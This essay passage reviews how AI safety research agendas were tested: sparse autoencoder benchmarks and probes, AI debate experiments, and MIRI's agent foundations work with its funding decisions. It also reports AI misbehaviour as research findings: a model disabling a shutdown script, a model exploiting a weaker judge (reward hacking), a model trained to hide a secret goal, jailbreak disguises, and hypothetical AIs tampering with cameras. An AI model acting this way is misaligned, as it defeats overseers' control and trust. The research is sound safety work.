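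The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, did best on five of the eight measures at normal levels of sparsity, but its trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was slightly worse than that of some rivals. As most other designs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 components, their reconstructions improved but they became worse at separating concepts. A researcher who looked only at the usual trade-off might have rejected Matryoshka and made its rivals bigger.

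The new measures also had limits. Matryoshka's advantage on the test of gender and profession disappeared on a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model represented those concepts too weakly for the test to work. So a benchmark can be premature for a particular model even if the benchmark and the method are both good.

### Three tests on practical tasks

The study of 113 classification tasks by Kantamneni and colleagues also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Their sparse autoencoder classifiers beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets when both used only the last word of each text. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a single dataset, using every word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried that approach, the sparse autoencoders won 19.6% of the time, but the figure fell to 8.7%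 once the ordinary classifiers also had a good way to use every word.

In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels say that results repeatedly looked promising until they worked hard on the baseline. They found this discouraging because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform it.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied concept detection and steering. To steer a model, a researcher adds a pattern to its internal activity while it writes, to try to push the text towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each test from existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder components. They checked whether each component could detect the concept in its description and steer a model towards it. A language model judged the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's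 instruction and read fluently.

The simplest competing method, difference in means, averages the model's activity on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The figures below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
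|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using the existing descriptions | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, choosing components with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The sparse autoencoders did badly on both tasks, but much of their trouble with detection arose because useful components often had the wrong descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best component for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a program that only counted words did about as well, and choosing better detectors did not improve steering.

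In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful user requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The examples included jailbreaks that disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. Some of the disguises appeared only in the test set.

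An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar disguises. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder components did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and no single component could fit even the training data well. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar disguises, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

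Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activity. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost relevant information.

### What the failures were evidence of

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would help with ambitious goals later, they should make something new possible now. They lowered the priority of basic research on them, citing their own results and several other groups' negative findings. They said their probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision.

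Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the probing test measured. He thought that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, one that split a model's activity into human concepts with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalised much better. If so, the test was premature, because good and bad autoencoders were about equally likely to fail it.

Another reader of the results gave a reason to expect this. The researchers had trained the linear probe on examples labelled according to their own concept of harmful intent. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. A sparse autoencoder that had found the model's own concept would then lose to the probe, even though the model's concept might be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

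Nanda replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so a tool that fails to find it has a problem whatever the explanation. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly worse than the linear probe's. He also said he had changed his mind because of several failures together, and because people had found so few convincing successes.

I think Marks is right that the test could not show whether the components matched the model's concepts. But many people had also hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply ready-made concepts for detecting and controlling behaviour, and the tests did give evidence on whether the autoencoders could do that.

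Marks suggested a fairer experiment, in which a person reads the descriptions of the components and tells the classifier which ones to use or ignore. This could help when nobody has examples that separate the right cue from a misleading one. He and his colleagues had used the approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it identified professions, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that the approach would work on harder ones. He still thinks interpretability could, in principle, solve problems of this kind.

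### Finding things nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

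Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one component of a sparse autoencoder responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as grammatical. On 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the component was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Examining logistic regression's mistakes could also reveal the bad labels, but Kantamneni and Engels found them easier to spot with sparse autoencoders and the existing tools for browsing them.

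Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find signs that a model tracks whether it can recall facts about a person or place. They have also used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to find signs that models plan ahead. A transcoder predicts what parts of a network will compute next, which helps researchers trace how one step leads to another.

A standard benchmark is poorly suited to discoveries like these because someone has to know the answers before the test begins. Marks and his colleagues worked around this with an auditing game, in which they trained a model to have a secret goal and researchers who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. Sparse autoencoders helped the researchers find it. The game tested fairly directly whether people could learn something unexpected about a model.

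Even here a simple baseline did well. The investigators could find revealing documents by searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model. This worked partly because the data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which a real case might not. Marks took the strong baseline as evidence that interpretability in general was less necessary for this kind of task than he had believed.

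### Google DeepMind's change of course

By the July 2025 interview, Nanda had lost confidence in the original aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. His view of the field had shifted from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several, and no longer thought it could prove that a model was safe.

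In December 2025 his team announced that it would organise its work around proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for goals researchers can't yet test directly. The team chooses a goal, such as stopping future models from recognising tests, and then looks for a related task on current models. Before relying on the task, researchers should ask whether succeeding at it would convince them that they had made progress on the goal.

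In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda attributes the decision partly to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction and sparsity, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team learned more once it began asking what people could do with the technique. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler tools were better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to study.

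He was also impressed by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple contrasts between internal states helped reveal how recognising a test affected the model. This work was possible only because models had become capable enough to recognise tests. With better models to study, the team had less reason to rely on artificial measures.

DeepMind's team now tries the simplest method first, even if it does not involve looking inside the model. In one case, a model solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it stopped disabling the script. This answered their question, so they did not use more elaborate techniques.

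The team accepts that researchers can overfit a proxy task. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without writing anything like that. The team therefore treats the tasks as replaceable, and it still allows time-limited exploratory work. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic relies less on such tasks during a project. It investigates whatever looks interesting inside a model and uses objective tasks mainly at the end, to check its findings.

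### Arguments against the change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected that asking how each project will help tends to steer people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Ngo also worries that safety researchers have settled for small reductions in risk and stopped trying to understand intelligence.

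Other researchers replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that some people honestly expect those improvements to reduce the risk a lot. Nanda's team agreed that part of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, but thought it already attracted too many interpretability researchers. Both of Ngo's examples are success stories, which limits their value as evidence. His argument better supports protecting some open-ended work than having any particular team do it.

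Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, has defended the ambitious goal. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can help researchers choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well, much as a debugger shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step. He also thinks deep understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems that work differently from today's. DeepMind's team doubts that researchers can tell in advance which insights will carry over, and expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current ones fairly closely.

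Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had the opposite complaint. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, had left it out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, and thought its disappointing results were "entirely foreseeable". He blamed the field's excessive admiration for a few leading figures. He deserves some credit for stating his scepticism publicly before the results came in. But a general prediction that an ambitious agenda will disappoint is often right, and no one could have inferred from it that sparse autoencoders would be better at discovery than at detection.

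In 2026, a critic of proxy tasks repeated the earlier complaint that scores will crowd out understanding. The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that the descriptions could include reasoning not present in the activity. Such a tool might raise a score while giving people a false picture of the model.

That danger is real, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they have found a mechanism can predict what will happen when they change it, and then check. Predictions would also help check the descriptions, since an invented thought should be a poor guide to what the model does next. Explanations that don't yet lead to testable predictions are harder to protect, and the pragmatic approach will probably lose some good ones.

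### Was the standard too early, too late or wrong?

The measure that guided most early work on sparse autoencoders showed whether an autoencoder kept enough information to be worth studying. But it could not distinguish useful concepts from ones that only made the list sparser, so researchers could improve their scores for a year without learning whether their autoencoders were useful.

The practical tests came late, even though researchers were already using linear probes when sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023 and could have compared the two within months. Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence that such an early comparison would not have been premature, at least for classification. They compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the task over that period. Testing the first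 design in 2023 would probably have given a similar answer, before many people had spent a year refining the others.

Ending all work on sparse autoencoders because of that answer would still have been a mistake. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to the AxBench steering test with a better way to choose and label components. Their sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight method of retraining a model. In the original comparison, LoRA had scored 0.615 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. They also found evidence that very sparse components may not be necessary for steering. The earlier failure was partly due to poor labelling. But the new method uses supervision, so it gives up some of the original appeal of finding concepts without being told what to look for.

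DeepMind's decision was more limited than a funding requirement would have been. One team moved its own effort elsewhere but kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, and other groups could continue working on them. That seems reasonable given how many researchers were already studying sparse autoencoders. The same decision by every laboratory and funder would have been much harder to justify, especially before the steering result.

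Checks that take little compute, like the one for saliency maps, would have been useful earlier for sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable components even in language models with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. On classification tasks using five components, these versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A version that allowed small adjustments to its random components sometimes reconstructed the model's activity better than a fully trained autoencoder of the basic design. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. Researchers could have run the same comparison in 2023 with little more than the compute needed to train another autoencoder.

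## Debate as a way to supervise AI: early null results and later gains

Researchers refined sparse autoencoders for over a year before testing them properly on practical tasks, but debate researchers ran realistic tests while their method was still a rough idea. The first results were disappointing. Some of the same researchers then changed the design and got better results, though it is not obvious which change mattered or how much we can conclude about the original idea from the improvement.

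### The proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two equally capable systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and developers train both systems to win.

They illustrate the idea with a mathematical example. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can ask her how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 30 splits, Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

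More generally, let H be a quick check that the judge can perform on a question q and a series of statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means she can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until the judge's check comes out in her favour. With a single adviser, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

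With human judges and real AI systems, the proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, training produces debaters good enough to find the refutations, and judges follow those refutations and give up false beliefs. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether these conditions would hold.

In their own experiment, an image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar could not misreport a pixel and had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

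In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say which step contained the mistake. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Two null results with human readers

The first two large tests used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers,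 and could search the story during that time.

On about half of the questions, hurried and careful readers had singled out the same wrong answer as tempting. The workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The quotations seemed to help, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues warned that this was not strong evidence against debate in general, and suggested that debate might work only if the two sides could answer each other.

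*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this. Writers added a reply to each of the existing arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgement and allowed them to abstain. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first arguments and 72.2% with the replies as well. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension.

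### Better results when judges could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY but changed most of the other conditions. The judges could not open the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

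The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, since judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and 74% when it argued for the right one. This comparison is therefore better evidence about GPT-4's skill than about debate.

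A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found an advantage with AI debaters. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. One would expect this if lies are easier to refute than to defend, at least on these questions.

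| Experiment on QuALITY | Judge's access to the story | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 2022 | 90 seconds | Quotations only | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Two turns, 2022 | 5 minutes | Quotations only | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | None | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | None | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges, 2024 | None | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
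| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judges, 2024 | None | Consultancy | 54% | 76% |

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Hiding a story from the judge only crudely imitates the gap between a person and a much more capable AI system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and image understanding in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters. All the judges were AI models.

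Debate did better than consultancy on every kind of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the weaker judge answer alone. Debate usually helped when only the debaters could see the article, though giving the judge the article helped more.

By 2026 researchers had a clearer idea of when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate made no difference in the other two.

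In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could measure both properties before relying on debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges, with 507 participants across all their experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The result is encouraging because about half the participants began with a false view of the topic, and Irving and colleagues had worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear. But guessing would give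 50%, and the debate group started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

Among AI judges without an assigned opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of these experiments only prompted existing models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge rewarded solutions it judged correct. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

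In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The gain over ordinary training is small, but it probably matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

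The researchers had to limit critics to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge tended to reward longer answers. The researchers think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add similar restrictions. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

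Theorists have meanwhile worked on the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. Their 2025 protocol, "prover-estimator debate", addresses obfuscated arguments directly, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits it with progress on the problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much human oversight a debate requires.

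Human error is still a problem for the theory. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic mistakes by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might help. In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues combined several human judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

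### Which change made the difference

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the early debates had been too short, as did Michael and colleagues. Later results give this explanation little support. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not make AI judges more accurate, and that human judges did no better when they could ask questions. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave most of the benefit.

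Debaters may still argue differently when they expect a reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained as consultants. Even when each side made only one statement, so that both formats looked identical to the judge, the judge was more accurate with the models trained for debate.

Access to evidence seems to matter more. In the 2022 experiments, the judges who saw no arguments could still search the story and read quotations chosen by writers on opposing sides, so they already had some of the benefit of a debate. AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left only the verified quotations, and less accurate when they removed the quotations. This fits the earlier finding that arguments added nothing to the quotations.

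The apparent gain from debate also depends on what it is compared with. In these experiments, a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. In a variation by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant argued for the answer it thought was correct. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a similar version of debate. But judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate made them much better at noticing when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, which is important if their verdicts will train the next model.

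### What the first failures showed

The 2022 experiments reasonably tested whether written arguments help someone who already has the story and quotations from both sides, but they were premature as a test of debate as a way to supervise AI. Nobody had trained the debaters against each other, and the judges had little need for their help. A method that would eventually work could easily have failed under those conditions.

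The earlier results were more useful as feedback. Michael and colleagues compared their design with the earlier ones and explained why each change might help. But they changed the judge's access, the length of the debates, the judge's role and the comparison all at once, so they could not tell which change was responsible for their success. They would have learned more about the earlier failure by repeating the 2022 experiment with one change, hiding the story from the judge.

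A sceptic could say that researchers kept changing the test until debate passed. Michael and colleagues settled several rules in pilot experiments and added the consultancy comparison only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting data. Kenton and colleagues admitted that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. A win under favourable conditions, like Greenberg and Buxton's existence proofs, is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere.

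In 2018, well before the null results, Irving and colleagues proposed hiding information from the judge. Later researchers made the test harder by showing judges all the material and by letting consultants choose which answer to defend. Debate's advantage often shrank or disappeared, and the researchers published those results too. The gains of 2023 and 2024 therefore overstated how much debate helps in general, but some gains remained in the harder tests.

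If every funder had stopped supporting debate experiments because of the 2022 results, researchers might not have learned when a critic is likely to help, or that debate can keep a weak judge reliable during training. They might still have learned some of this from other work, since other researchers were already using AI-written criticisms to help people find flaws in summaries. The theoretical work could also have continued without the experiments.

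Michael and colleagues kept working for almost a year after their first pilots. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of human judging, and Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models in their 2024 study. These are modest amounts of time and computation for AI research, although nobody knows what the same people would have achieved on another agenda. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Researchers still don't know whether debate works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

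## Agent foundations and other theory without experiments

Debate researchers can score their judges on questions with known answers, but researchers in agent foundations rarely have an experiment to run. They use mathematics to study how an ideal agent should reason with limited time to think, how it should make decisions, and when it can trust its own conclusions. They hope that understanding these questions will help people see what could go wrong in real AI systems.

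The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013. Theoretical work like MIRI's is hard to evaluate because a reviewer can agree that a theorem is correct and still have no idea whether it matters.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose you know exactly how a program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, but you haven't had time to run it. You are unsure of the answer, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. If one statement implies another, the theory requires you to be at least as confident of the second as of the first. Any true statement about that digit follows from basic arithmetic, so you would have to be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

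*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that it was not clear what would count as a solution. Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have, some of which go back to 1950. For example, about 30% of the statements to which it gives a 30% probability should turn out true, and it should avoid extreme confidence without a proof. A computer should also be able to run the method. This requirement ruled out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, because no program can even approximate that proposal.

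Garrabrant and colleagues replaced most of the list with a single criterion. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market that has a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so when the reasoner assigns a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The prices change each day as the reasoner thinks and as a slow, reliable process proves new theorems. Roughly, the reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out the trades in polynomial time, which rules out strategies that need exponentially growing amounts of computation.

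Suppose the reasoner always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share, wait until someone computed the digit, then sell a share on a later digit, and repeat this forever. Only about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so the trader would make about 40 cents per share on average. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to lower the price to about 10 cents, unless it finds a quick way to predict the digits.

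Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many of the desired properties. The algorithm's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

This was real progress on an old problem, but the researchers called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its computing resources inefficiently and can't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The proofs also don't show whether the algorithm will help anyone build a safer AI system.

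### Open Philanthropy's two decisions

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, evaluated MIRI's research unusually thoroughly while considering how much to give. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two reading each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

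No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after a presentation instead.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clear exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' view by comparing the total output to one to three years of work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

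MIRI thought the test was premature. It had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, even if MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its agenda. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

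Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. It had decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment could be wrong, since few people were qualified to make it. It also wanted more variety in the field, and credited MIRI with drawing attention early to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

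A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the main change was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so enthusiastic with comparable qualifications. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

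One enthusiastic review can deserve more weight than several lukewarm ones. If reviewers tend to be unimpressed by unfamiliar theory whatever its quality, an expert's enthusiasm is stronger evidence than a lukewarm response. However, a funder that keeps asking experts until it finds an enthusiast will eventually find one, and enthusiasm about a theorem's quality is only indirect evidence of its relevance to AI safety.

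### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI shifted its main effort to engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020. Its executive director, Nate Soares, concluded that this effort had "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size during the regrouping that followed, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was to persuade the public and governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. At the end of that June, the agent foundations team left. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time.

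This is partly what Open Philanthropy's advisors had feared eight years earlier, though running out of time is different from making no progress, and MIRI praised some of the team's work as "stellar". One reader of the announcement found the decision odd, because the point of a pause would be to use the extra time, and this research was an obvious way to use it. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders had too little hope in this agenda to keep supporting it themselves.

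After the separation, the researcher Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding. MIRI has continued in its new direction, and its *Announcing* (2026) promotes AI StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news for the public.

Other groups have continued the theoretical work. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for the third Agent Foundations conference, planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University. It had about 35 places, and its topics included logical induction. Posts on the LessWrong page of Dellago, one of the conference's organisers, describe two new ventures. AIXI Labs works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and aims to develop safety measures from the theory. Principia, in London, studies how machine-learning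 systems form representations and generalise.

### Proposing a method and trying to break it

Theorists can test their ideas without experiments by proving a claim, finding a counterexample, or trying a general method on a small problem whose answer they already know. Paul Christiano built a research method around counterexamples and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2016, he was the advisor who tended to be most optimistic about MIRI's work.

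In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between two tasks. He thinks of a way to train an AI system that might keep it from deceiving people and resisting correction, then looks for a plausible story in which the training goes badly wrong. The story doesn't have to be likely, but if it is coherent and doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world, he rejects the proposal or tries to repair it.

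He gives a series of examples:

1. Train an AI to choose plans whose results look good to people on predicted video. This could fail if the AI understands the world better than its judges and finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras.
2. Give the judges AI assistants, perhaps using debate, to point out what they have missed. This could fail if the AI learned its picture of the world through a search too large for any assistant to repeat or divide into smaller tasks. The assistants might then be unable to explain what is happening off camera.
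3. Make the AI use a picture of the world that people can understand with help. This could fail if the best predictions come from simulating atoms, without any explicit link to the things people care about.

Christiano checks the counterexamples as well as the proposals. He found a mistake in the third story. An AI can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer running the simulation. He replaced the atoms with a less detailed but still alien picture of the world, and concluded that the basic problem remained.

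This is a very strict test for an individual proposal, since one story of failure is enough to reject it. But it gives the agenda as a whole useful feedback, because each failure gives the next proposal a specific problem to solve. Strictness does little harm here because nobody has built anything yet. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy he could not break. If every strategy failed, he hoped to combine the failures into an explanation of why the problem might be impossible, which he would also count as success.

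The method depends heavily on what counts as plausible. The objection that "the network might learn something unexpected" would defeat every proposal, so a useful failure story has to describe how the harm comes about. A proposal that fails in a strange imaginary case might also work well in practice. Christiano replies that a technique that can't handle simple reasoning is unlikely to handle complicated reasoning. A proposal may also survive only because its critics lacked imagination. Christiano expected to need years of failed attempts to break a proposal, followed by far more practical work than theory.

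ARC applied the method in its first technical report, on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to tell people what it knows. A "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case in which the model would give bad answers to straightforward questions despite knowing better. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited the public to join in and admitted that it could break every strategy it had thought of so far.

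### Estimating rare failures without sampling

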